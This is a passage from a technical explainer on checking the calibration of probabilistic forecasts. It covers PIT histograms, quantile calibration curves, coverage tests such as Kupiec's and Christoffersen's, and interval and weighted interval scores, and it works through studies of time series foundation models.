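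Biases in opposite directions can also produce a U shape. Suppose the distributions have the correct width, but half are one standard deviation too high and half are one standard deviation too low. The shares in the table's three columns are then 20%, 12% and 20%, almost the same as for distributions that are too narrow. Widening the distributions would roughly flatten the histogram in both cases, but for the biased forecasts it would be better to find out which are too high and which are too low, and correct them. Hamill warned about this ambiguity in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001).

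Opposite faults in different regimes can also cancel in the overall histogram. Model A's stated uncertainty is too large in the calm regime, which produces a humped histogram, and too small in the volatile regime, which produces a U-shaped one. With 20 bins, each of the two end bins holds the correct 5% of the values overall, because the shortfall in one regime offsets the excess in the other. The bins' expected overall shares range from 4.0% to 5.6%. With 1,000 forecasts, none of these shares differs from 5% by more than about 1.5 standard errors, so the overall histogram could easily look flat.

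Formal tests can check whether PIT values are evenly spread, but the usual tests assume that the values are independent. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, advise against formal tests in most applied settings because forecasts, and therefore PIT values, are often correlated.

### Quantile calibration curves

A quantile calibration curve plots the share of outcomes at or below each predicted quantile against the quantile's level. For example, 90% of outcomes should fall at or below the predicted 90% quantile. The curve contains the same information as the PIT histogram, since the share of outcomes at or below the 90% quantile is the share of PIT values at or below 0.9. The curve is convenient for models that output a few quantiles rather than a full distribution.

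If forecasts are too low, the whole curve is below the diagonal. If the distributions are too narrow, the curve is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. In the table's example of narrow distributions, 20% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 80% fall below the 90% quantile.

*t0* (2026) applies this check to a time series foundation model, which is pretrained on many series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. On 97 forecasting tasks from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, 50.0% of outcomes fell below the predicted median. At all eleven quantile levels tested, the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile was within 1.4 percentage points of the nominal level. The 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes. When every dataset had equal weight, coverage was 77.7%, and the quantiles at most levels were slightly too low because the smaller datasets,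 whose quantiles ran low, counted for more.

The same model did much worse in the tails. It produces no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, and its software returned the nearest available quantile for any request outside that range, so 10.9% of outcomes fell below the supposed 1% quantile. A safety margin set at that quantile would have failed about eleven times as often as expected. A calibration curve drawn from 10% to 90% would not have revealed the problem. Extending the distribution with exponential tails reduced the share of outcomes below the 1% quantile to 1.6%.

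### A flat histogram from faulty forecasts

Hamill's best-known point is that a flat histogram can come from unreliable forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues included his example in their simulation, where the outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1. Hamill's forecaster knows μ but always issues the wrong distribution. The mean is 0.5 too high in a third of the forecasts and 0.5 too low in another third. The rest have the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

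The errors almost cancel. The share of outcomes below the 5% quantile is 12.6% when the mean is too high, 1.6% when it is too low and 1.6% when the distribution is too wide, for an average of 5.3%. At any level, the share of PIT values below that level differs from it by at most 0.32 percentage points, so detecting the fault from the histogram would take tens of thousands of forecasts. The 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes in the simulation.

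A proper score, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), does detect it. The CRPS extends the Brier score to numeric forecasts by adding up the Brier scores for the event "the outcome is at most x" over all thresholds x. Hamill's forecaster scored 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster. In practice there is no ideal forecaster to compare with, so a score of 0.61 alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

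A separate histogram for each of the three kinds of forecast would show two slopes and a hump. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) reports that several meteorologists have proposed splitting forecasts in this way. The paper also reports that weather centres often monitor and tune their ensembles only by comparing the average ensemble variance with the mean squared error. This comparison has a similar weakness, and tuning an ensemble to pass it can make the forecasts worse.

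### Stronger and weaker kinds of calibration

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) orders the main definitions of calibration, which helps identify the conditions a forecaster must satisfy to rule out such cancellation.

| Kind of calibration | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same forecast distribution, outcomes follow that distribution |
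| Quantile calibration | Among cases with the same predicted quantile, the right share of outcomes falls below it, at every level |
| Threshold calibration | Among cases with the same stated probability of an outcome at or below a threshold, that event happens with the stated frequency, for every threshold |
| Probabilistic calibration | PIT values are evenly spread over all cases |
| Marginal calibration | The average of the forecast distributions matches the overall distribution of outcomes |

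Auto-calibration is the strongest of these forms of calibration. Quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent if the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range and meet a further technical condition. Auto-calibration implies both, and they in turn imply probabilistic and marginal calibration. These implications follow from averaging. For example, if 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile in every group of cases, then 10% do overall.

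The implications don't hold in reverse. In one of Gneiting and Resin's examples, a model is both probabilistically and marginally calibrated but wrong in every case. Outcomes in this example fall into a low, middle or high range, and three types of case are equally common.

| Type of case | Stated probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
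| 2 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 3 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Within each range, outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere. The stated and true probabilities both average one third for each range, so the model is marginally calibrated. Its PIT values are also evenly spread. For example, the share of outcomes below the 25% quantile is 25% in type 1, 10% in type 2 and 40% in type 3, which averages to 25%. But in type 2 the model gives the middle range a 50% probability when the true probability is 80%. A calibration curve for a threshold halfway through the middle range would show a fault, because outcomes fall below that threshold 55% of the time when the model gives a 62.5% chance.

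Auto-calibration also has limits, because it conditions only on the forecast. Suppose model A's builder replaces its normal distribution with the true mixture of errors, 80% calm and 20% volatile, but the model still doesn't use which regime holds. If the regime is unrelated to the point forecast, the new model is auto-calibrated. But its 90% interval hardly changes, so it still covers too many outcomes in the calm regime and too few in the volatile one. No check that uses only the forecasts and outcomes can detect this fault.

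A second forecaster can provide the missing information. Strähl and Ziegel define a forecast as cross-calibrated if its PIT values are evenly spread whatever the other forecasters predict. In their example, one forecaster knows the current variance and another knows only its distribution. Both use their information correctly, but only the better-informed one is cross-calibrated. Similarly, an analyst could sort model A's PIT values by the interval width of a rival model that reacts to volatility.

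### Quantile loss and point accuracy

Evaluations of time series foundation models usually report a single score for the whole distribution, the weighted quantile loss. It starts from the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile z at level q and an outcome y, the pinball loss is

- q × (y − z) if the outcome is above the quantile
- (1 − q) × (z − y) if it is below.

If a model forecasts a 90% quantile of 130, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for an outcome of 140 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for an outcome of 120. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit when the outcome is below it. These effects balance when the outcome is below the forecast 90% of the time, so the expected loss is lowest at the true 90% quantile.

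According to *t0*, GIFT-Eval scores forecasts at nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%. At each level, it sums twice the pinball loss over all forecasts and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. The average of the nine results approximates the CRPS, scaled by the size of the outcomes. At the 50% level, twice the pinball loss equals the absolute error of the median forecast.

The weighted quantile loss is a sound overall score but a poor measure of calibration. For a model whose residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss before scaling is 0.617 if its forecasts use the correct standard deviation. If they use half the true value, the model's 80% intervals cover only 48% of outcomes, but the loss rises by just 6%, to 0.657. A perfectly calibrated model with residuals twice as large has a loss of 1.235, so it would rank far behind the overconfident model.

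*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the weighted quantile loss closely tracked the error of the median forecast on real blood glucose readings. ARIMA, a traditional statistical model, ranked as the best calibrated by this loss, but not by a direct measure of calibration.

### Five pretrained models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues measured this directly by averaging the absolute distance between the quantile calibration curve and the diagonal at the nine levels from 10% to 90%. A score of 0 is perfect. A model whose quantiles are always too high or always too low scores 0.5, and the overconfident model in the example above scores 0.10.

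They tested five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on hourly product reviews, daily shop sales, glucose readings, heart rates, daily crime reports and monthly patent counts. The baselines were ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network, both trained on each dataset. The foundation models were generally better calibrated than the baselines, with errors mostly near or below 0.05. On the patent data, however, every model was overconfident and had a large error. On the reviews, sales and crime data, the foundation models' errors stayed near or below 0.05 even 64 steps ahead.

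The models showed no consistent tendency towards overconfidence, unlike many image and language models. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because developers train the forecasting models on the quantile loss, which rewards correct quantiles. The researchers also trained alternative output layers to test whether the form of the output matters. Normal distributions were consistently too wide, while three more flexible forms performed about equally well.

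Some models can produce only a limited number of steps at a time, so they make long forecasts by treating their own output as observations and continuing from there. All the models that did this were overconfident over long ranges. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps and one common way of continuing, average coverage was often more than 15 percentage points too low. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole range at once, tended to be better calibrated.

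### Pooled, per-horizon and quantile-conditioned errors

Averaging over steps can hide errors, just as averaging over regimes did for model A. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures this effect for 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, each a dataset at a particular time resolution. It uses the same nine levels as Adler and colleagues and defines three errors.

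For a level τ and a forecast step h, let r be the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile, minus τ. Let c be the probability that the outcome is at or below the predicted quantile, given that quantile's value. Then

- pooled error = the average over levels of |the average of r over steps|
- per-horizon error = the average of |r| over levels and steps
- quantile-conditioned error = the average of |c − τ| over levels, steps and forecasts.

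The pooled error never exceeds the per-horizon error, which never exceeds the quantile-conditioned error. Positive and negative terms can cancel in an average, so the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Applying this to r across steps proves the first inequality. For the second, r at a given step is the average of c − τ over all the forecasts for that step, so |r| is at most the average of |c − τ|.

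An invented example with two steps and only the 90% level shows the difference. Half of the predicted quantiles at each step are low and half are high.

| | Low predicted quantile | High predicted quantile | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: share of outcomes below the quantile | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Step 2: share of outcomes below the quantile | 74% | 94% | 84% |

The overall share is 90%, so the pooled error is zero. The per-horizon error is 6 percentage points, because one step is 6 points too high and the other is 6 points too low. The four groups are off by 2, 10, 16 and 4 points, so the quantile-conditioned error averages 8 points.

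On the real data, the per-horizon error was larger than the pooled error for 98% of model-dataset pairs, and 40% larger on average. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Pooled | Per-horizon | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
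| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Moirai-Large has a much lower pooled error than TimesFM-2.5, but their quantile-conditioned errors are almost equal. Sundial is poorly calibrated on every measure, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

Some of the increase from left to right is noise, for the same reason that chance raises the expected calibration error. To estimate how large the increase from per-horizon to quantile-conditioned error would be if coverage were unrelated to the predicted value, the study shuffled the coverage records among series. For TiRex, chance accounts for about half of that increase. Still, the gap between pooled and per-horizon error was statistically significant for 82% of the pairs that could be tested, and the gap between per-horizon and quantile-conditioned error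 for 65%.

The quantile-conditioned estimate can also be too low. It uses isotonic regression, so it detects coverage that rises with the predicted value but can miss coverage that falls with it.

Datasets with many identical outcomes cause the opposite problem. Solar power at night is always zero, so a perfect forecast has every quantile at zero. The study counts an outcome equal to a quantile as falling below it, so 100% of these outcomes count as below the 10% quantile, and a perfect forecast appears to be off by 90 percentage points. Randomised PIT values would avoid this. Excluding such datasets made little difference to the average results.

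### Pollution peaks and congested roads

A small pooled error can hide larger errors at particular forecast levels. In the study, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly air pollution had a pooled error of only 0.015, but 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile when it predicted pollution peaks, and only 2% did when its predictions were lowest. A city that based health warnings on the 10% quantile would have issued too many.

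Chronos-T5-Small had a pooled error of 0.031 on Seattle traffic speeds measured every five minutes. When it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile, compared with 4% when it predicted the fastest traffic. Pollution peaks tended to be lower than the model predicted, and congested traffic tended to be faster, so its predictions were too extreme in both cases. The same pattern appeared in the study's other examples, which included electricity demand.

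Errors can also cancel across the day. On hourly Seattle speeds, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.008, but its per-horizon error was 0.098. Its coverage varied with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points. Someone planning a delivery for a particular hour would face the full error for that hour.

Errors at different horizons can cancel more when pooled over longer forecasts. For the 21 configurations with forecasts of several lengths, the gap between pooled and per-horizon error grew from 0.017 for short forecasts (49 steps on average) to 0.047 for long ones (737 steps on average). The pooled error also grew, from 0.056 to 0.097.

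### How far the two studies agree

The two studies' results largely agree on pooled calibration. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which appear in both, have pooled errors of about 0.05 in the larger study, in line with Adler and colleagues' results. Ten of the 14 models in the larger study have pooled errors between 0.048 and 0.065. The models with much larger errors, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, weren't in the earlier study, which tested only models that predict quantiles directly. Both studies also found that calibration worsens over long ranges.

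Adler and colleagues conclude from this that the models are well calibrated, while the later study describes miscalibration as widespread. They disagree mostly about which kind of calibration matters. A pooled error of 0.05 is reassuring for someone who will use thousands of forecasts and cares only about the total number of misses, such as an insurer with many small policies. It is much less reassuring for someone who acts only on forecasts of pollution peaks.

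Neither study establishes how the models would behave after deployment in changing conditions. Adler and colleagues list the effect of distribution shift as an open question. Their main results also stop at the 10% and 90% levels. The later study tested four models at more extreme levels. Chronos-2's average error at the 1% level was about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself.

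### Relabelling the quantiles

The simplest way to recalibrate numeric forecasts is to keep a model's quantiles but change their probability levels. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered only 77% of outcomes. In the earliest part of the data, 5% of outcomes fell below the model's 2.1% quantile, and 95% fell below its 97.5% quantile. Using those two quantiles as the limits of the 90% interval raised coverage on the later data to 91%.

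Relabelling applies the same set of new labels to every step and every forecast. If the overall quantile calibration curve has no jumps, some relabelling always reduces the pooled error to zero, at least on the data used to choose the labels, but no relabelling can remove errors that differ between steps. In the invented example, 96% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile at step 1 and 84% do at step 2. Choosing a higher quantile can bring step 2 up to 90% but can't lower step 1, and choosing a lower one can bring step 1 down to 90% but can't raise step 2. One step therefore remains at least 6 points off, so the per-horizon error is at least 3 points.

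In general, relabelling cannot reduce the per-horizon error below half of the horizon gap, which is the original per-horizon error minus the original pooled error. For one level and H steps, let P be the sum of the positive values of r and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The per-horizon error is (P + N)/H and the pooled error is |P − N|/H, so the gap is 2 min(P, N)/H. Relabelling moves coverage in the same direction at every step, or leaves it unchanged. If coverage rises, an error of at least P/H remains, and if it falls, at least N/H remains. Both are at least half of the gap. Averaging over levels gives the same result for the full measure.

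Relabelling can increase the quantile-conditioned error. The study constructs an example in which a model predicts the same median in two regimes, one where nearly all outcomes fall below it and one where few do. Any relabelling that corrects the overall share of outcomes below the prediction has to use a different quantile, whose value differs between the regimes. Conditioning on that value reveals errors that were hidden when both regimes had the same prediction. Relabelling rarely increased the error in the experiments.

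To measure the gains in practice, the study fitted the new labels on the earliest 20% of each series' forecasts and tested them on the rest, using 42 configurations with enough data. With isotonic regression, the average reductions were

- 37% for the pooled error
- 19% for the per-horizon error
- 15% for the quantile-conditioned error.

The horizon gap grew by 24%, because relabelling removed error that the steps shared and left the differences between them. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, whose errors were mostly the same everywhere, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. Recalibration reduced the per-horizon error for 62% of the pairs of model and dataset. For the hourly traffic forecasts whose errors varied with the time of day, it raised that error from 0.105 to 0.117 on the later data.

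Other recalibration methods, including Platt scaling, gave similar results, since they all estimate the same curve. The results differed when the study fitted the methods on the 10% to 90% levels and then applied them to the tails. At the 1% level, the average error was 7.7 percentage points without recalibration, 10.3 with isotonic regression and 3.9 with Platt scaling, which extends the curve smoothly beyond the levels used to fit it.

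The gains depended strongly on which data supplied the labels. Pooled error fell by 37% when the 20% came from the earliest part of the data and by 67% when it was chosen at random, probably because a random sample includes forecasts from the same period as the test. A deployed model can be recalibrated only on past data, so 37% is the realistic figure.

Correcting the remaining errors would require different labels for different steps or predicted values, and each set of labels would be based on less data. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists several more flexible methods, including one that shifts intervals to correct recent bias and one that builds joint ranges for all the steps of a forecast. Researchers developed these methods for other kinds of forecasting model and, according to the survey, had not yet tested them on foundation models.

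## Counting how often prediction intervals contain the outcome

Many forecasting systems store only a prediction interval, and the simplest way to check these intervals is to count how often they contain the outcome. Marginal coverage is the share of all forecasts whose interval contains the outcome. If 212 of 250 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, marginal coverage is 84.8% and the other 38 forecasts are misses.

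### Misses above and below the interval

A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so 250 forecasts should produce about 12.5 misses on each side. The table shows two faults that each produce about 38 misses when residuals are normal.

| Fault | Misses below | Misses above | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow (true standard deviation 1.15 times the stated one) | 19 | 19 | Widen by 15% |
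| Forecasts too low by 0.56 standard deviations | 3 | 35 | Raise the forecasts |

Widening the biased model's intervals by 14% would also bring its coverage to 90%, but nearly all the remaining misses would still be above the interval. Such an uneven split is unlikely to be due to chance. If misses were equally likely on either side, the number above the interval would average 19, with a standard deviation of about 3.

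Some methods set the two limits separately for this reason. Conformal prediction, which derives an interval's width from the model's past errors, can allot half of the permitted misses to each side. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) provides software with this option.

Too few misses can also indicate a fault. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts as fan charts, whose bands widen with the horizon. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (2001) found the forecasts well calibrated for the current quarter but less so a year ahead. The bands widened too quickly, and outcomes didn't justify the Bank's concern about upside risks.

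### Kupiec's test of the number of misses

The standard test of marginal coverage comes from Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). Suppose x of n forecasts miss, so that the observed miss rate is p = x/n, and the intervals should miss at a rate of α. The statistic is

LR = 2 × [x ln(p/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − p)/(1 − α))]

The likelihood-ratio test for coverage compares the probability of the recorded sequence of hits and misses under the observed miss rate with its probability under the nominal rate. The test statistic is zero when the two rates are equal. If the intervals are correct and the misses are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 5% of the time.

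With 38 misses in 250 forecasts, p is 0.152 and α is 0.10. The first term is 38 × ln(1.52) = 15.91, and the second is 212 × ln(0.942) = −12.62. Twice their sum is 6.6, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A model with true coverage of 90% would produce a statistic that large about 1% of the time. Any count from 17 to 34 misses, or coverage between 86.4% and 93.2%, passes the test at the 5% level.

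Kupiec designed the test for value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on a small share of days, such as 1%. Value-at-risk is in effect a prediction interval with one limit. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes US rules that raised a bank's capital requirement according to how many of its losses exceeded value-at-risk in 250 trading days. Four or fewer such losses had no effect, even if they all came in the same week.

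### Scattered and clustered misses

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only the overall miss rate and implicitly assumed constant error variance. When volatility changes, as in the calm and volatile example, the overall rate can be right even though misses cluster. Christoffersen's test checks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss.

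Suppose the 250 forecasts are of electricity demand, made twice a day for about four months. The 38 misses might be scattered over the whole period, or they might all fall in a single month with 60 forecasts. The test sorts pairs of successive forecasts by whether each forecast was a hit (outcome inside the interval) or a miss, and counts the pairs in each group.

| | Scattered | Packed into one month |
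|---|---|---|
| Hit, then hit (T₀₀) | 179 | 197 |
| Hit, then miss (T₀₁) | 32 | 14 |
| Miss, then hit (T₁₀) | 32 | 14 |
| Miss, then miss (T₁₁) | 6 | 24 |
| Miss rate after a hit (π₀₁) | 15% | 7% |
| Miss rate after a miss (π₁₁) | 16% | 63% |
| Kupiec's statistic | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Independence statistic | 0.01 | 59.7 |

The independence statistic is another likelihood ratio. With separate miss rates after hits and after misses, the likelihood of the record is

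L₁ = (1 − π₀₁)^T₀₀ × π₀₁^T₀₁ × (1 − π₁₁)^T₁₀ × π₁₁^T₁₁

L₀ is the same expression with both miss rates replaced by a common rate, here 38/249. The statistic is 2 ln(L₁/L₀), and the 5% threshold is again 3.84.

Kupiec's test gives the same result for both records, but they call for different responses. If the misses are scattered, the intervals are slightly too narrow throughout, and widening them by 15% should fix the problem. If the misses all fall in one month, coverage was 37% that month and 100% on the other 190 forecasts. Widening every interval by 15% would still leave many of that month's misses, and it would widen intervals in other months that already covered every outcome. It would be more useful to find out what happened that month.

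Adding Kupiec's statistic to the independence statistic gives a joint test of both properties, with a threshold of 5.99. The packed record scores 66.3, far above the threshold. The scattered record scores 6.6 and fails by less than it did on Kupiec's test alone, because the joint test also checks for dependence between misses, which this record doesn't show. In Campbell's example of the reverse case, the overall miss rate is correct at 5%, but the rate after a miss is 20%. With a year of daily data, the independence test detects this dependence 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

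Christoffersen's test uses only consecutive forecasts, so it can fail to detect misses that tend to recur a week later. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the test inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day, and proposed a modified version and a regression-based alternative. Another approach is to test whether the time since the last miss affects the chance of a new one. In one comparison that Campbell cites, this approach detected an inaccurate model 46% of the time, against 28% for Christoffersen's test.

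Misses can cluster even when marginal coverage is correct. *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) illustrates this with almost 1,000 hourly wind speeds from the Horns Rev wind farm in Denmark. The forecast for every hour is the distribution of all those speeds, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Wind speed changes slowly, so an hour in the top 5% is likely to follow another. The misses cluster because the forecast doesn't use the latest wind speed.

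### Effective sample size

Dependence also reduces how much a given number of forecasts reveals about marginal coverage. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give the same precision. If the correlation between misses is ρ for neighbouring forecasts, ρ² for forecasts two apart and so on, then for a long record

effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

In the packed record, ρ is about 0.63 − 0.07, or 0.57 before rounding, so the 250 forecasts carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. The standard error of coverage rises from 1.9 percentage points to 3.6, and the shortfall of 5.2 points is only 1.4 standard errors. Even 3.6 points is too low, because a disturbance that lasts a month creates longer dependence than the formula assumes. The packed record is therefore overwhelming evidence that the intervals failed for a month but weak evidence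 that their long-run coverage differs from 90%. Kupiec's test does not reveal this, because its threshold assumes independence. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) notes that tests of the overall rate have some power to detect persistent correlation, so a record may fail such a test because its misses are clustered.

Forecasts more than one step ahead have dependent errors even when the model is as good as possible. A ten-day forecast issued on Monday and another issued on Tuesday share nine days of unexpected changes. In the model used in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022), two errors are independent if the periods from forecast date to target date don't overlap, and typically dependent if they do. For a series whose daily changes are independent and normal, 250 ten-day forecasts issued daily measure the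 average error only as precisely as 25 independent ones would. They measure coverage about as precisely as 50 independent ones would. Christoffersen's test would reject correct ten-day intervals unless it used only every tenth forecast or allowed for the overlap.

Series can also move together, which makes their misses correlated. If the misses of m series on the same date have a correlation of ρ between each pair, the effective number of series is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.2, 50 regions are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and adding regions can never raise the effective number above five. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, computes coverage on a given date as the share of locations whose intervals contain the outcome. If 50 locations had that correlation, the standard error of a 90% coverage figure would be 14 percentage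 points, rather than the 4 that independence implies.

One remedy is to average across series before calculating a standard error. *Trading Before a Committed Rebalance* (2026), which compares interval methods on four correlated market series, averages the four results for each date so that they count as one observation. It then allows for correlation between dates up to ten trading sessions apart. Analysts can also resample whole blocks of dates, as Han and Lin did. For calibration curves, Pinson and colleagues simulate calibrated forecasts with the same serial correlation as the real ones. In their simulations, the resulting consistency bars were much more accurate than bars calculated assuming independence.

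### How many forecasts a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a fault that exists. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the required number of independent forecasts is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the nominal coverage and p₁ is the true coverage.

| True coverage of 90% intervals | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
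| 80% | 86 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 88% | 1,856 |

A weekly forecast takes six years to produce 316 outcomes. With 250 forecasts, the chance of detecting coverage of 85% is about 70%, so passing the test isn't strong evidence that coverage is right. Each segment examined needs its own 316 forecasts, so ten equal segments need 3,160, before any allowance for repeated testing. Dependence raises the requirement further, and the ten-day forecasts above would need about 1,550 days.

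Intervals with high nominal levels are hard to test because misses are rare. Campbell reports Kupiec's result that, with a year of daily data, a test has only a 65% chance of detecting a bank whose loss limit is set to be exceeded on 3% of days instead of the required 1%. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90%, but a fault could then go undetected for longer.

Testing several levels at once uses more of the data. In Campbell's simulations, volatility varied over time and one model wrongly assumed that it was constant. Kupiec's test of the 1% limit rejected this model in 25.5% of one-year samples, while a test that also counted outcomes between the 1%, 5% and 10% quantiles rejected it in 33.3%. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, simulated longer samples of 500 forecasts and found that the tests still usually had less than a 75% chance of detecting a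 wrong model. They were better at detecting a distribution with the wrong shape than one whose variance changed in the wrong way.

### Coverage without useful intervals

Coverage alone is not a sufficient measure of interval quality, even with unlimited data. A forecaster could issue an infinite interval nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise, and coverage would be exactly 90% even though the intervals contained no information about the outcome.

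Adaptive conformal prediction can produce such intervals. It widens intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit by changing its target miss rate, which starts at 10% for a 90% interval. With a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers this rate by 4.5 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.5. Three misses in a row take it from 10% to −3.5%, which makes the interval infinite for at least the next seven forecasts. Wang and Girolimetto explain that the original method's guarantee of long-run coverage relies on allowing these infinite and empty intervals. The guarantee also doesn't apply to coverage in any particular period. When Wang and Girolimetto applied several conformal methods to electricity prices in five Australian regions, overall coverage was generally close to the nominal level, but coverage over rolling windows and the efficiency of the intervals varied between methods and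 horizons.

Analysts should therefore report average width alongside coverage. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) compared intervals based on recent errors with those based on the full history. At longer horizons, the intervals based on recent errors were narrower, even though they had no excess coverage that would have made them easy to narrow.

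An apparent improvement in coverage can also come from wider intervals. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) tested intervals for later publications of four inflation measures. Intervals designed to be safe under any dependence between the sources of error covered six more of 134 outcomes than intervals that assumed independence, but they were wider and had worse average scores. The study then widened the independence intervals to match, keeping their midpoints fixed, and this reproduced nearly all of the gain in coverage.

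### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better. For an interval from l to u with a permitted miss rate of α, and an outcome y, the score is

- u − l if the outcome is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if it is below
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if it is above.

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. If a hospital's interval for daily admissions is 104 to 136, the score is 32 for an outcome of 131 and 32 + 20 × 4 = 112 for an outcome of 140.

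The interval score formula follows from the pinball losses of the lower limit l, which is the α/2 quantile, and the upper limit u, which is the 1 − α/2 quantile. When the outcome y is inside the interval, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). When y is above the interval, they are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). The case below the interval is symmetrical. Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score. The score is proper because each pinball loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile.

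The infinite intervals in the earlier example have an infinite score, so issuing them does not produce a good result. Model A from the first section also scores worse than model B, with an average of 4.7 against 4.3.

### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines intervals at several levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains its use for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams in the United States. Each forecast consisted of a median and 11 intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. EpiFlow calls the WIS the de facto standard for evaluating epidemic forecasts.

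For a median m and K intervals with permitted miss rates α₁ to α_K,

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k]/(K + ½)

where IS_k is the interval score of interval k. The factor α_k/2 cancels the 2/α_k in the interval score, so a miss by one unit adds the same penalty at every level. Since (α_k/2) × IS_k is the sum of two pinball losses, and ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median, the WIS is twice the average pinball loss over all 2K + 1 quantiles. With many evenly spaced levels it approximates the CRPS. With no intervals at all, it is the absolute error of the median.

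Suppose the hospital forecasts a median of 120 patients, with a 50% interval of 113 to 127 and a 90% interval of 104 to 136, and 140 come.

| Part | Calculation | Contribution before dividing by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | ½ × 20 | 10 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × (14 + 4 × 13) | 16.5 |
| 90% interval | 0.05 × (32 + 20 × 4) | 5.6 |

The WIS is 32.1/2.5 = 12.8 admissions, of which 2.0 comes from the widths of the intervals and 10.8 from forecasting too low. Averaging these components over many forecasts shows whether wide intervals or misses add more to a model's score. But Bosse and colleagues warn that unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low don't necessarily indicate bias, because a well-calibrated forecast can have them.

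### Good scores with poor coverage

Like the quantile loss, the interval score ranks the previous section's overconfident model above the calibrated model with residuals twice as large. In the table, model C is the overconfident one, with a true standard deviation of 1 and a stated one of 0.5. Model D is the calibrated one, and its true and stated standard deviations are both 2.

| | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average interval score |
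|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 59% | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Model D | 90% | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Model C with correct widths | 90% | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Model C scores better than model D even though C's intervals miss the outcome four times as often as they should. This ranking is sensible for choosing between the two models as they stand, because the score weights each miss by its size and C's misses are small. But C would be a poor choice for someone who relies on 90% intervals to contain the outcome nine times in ten. The score alone also doesn't show that doubling the width of C's intervals would cut the score by a third.

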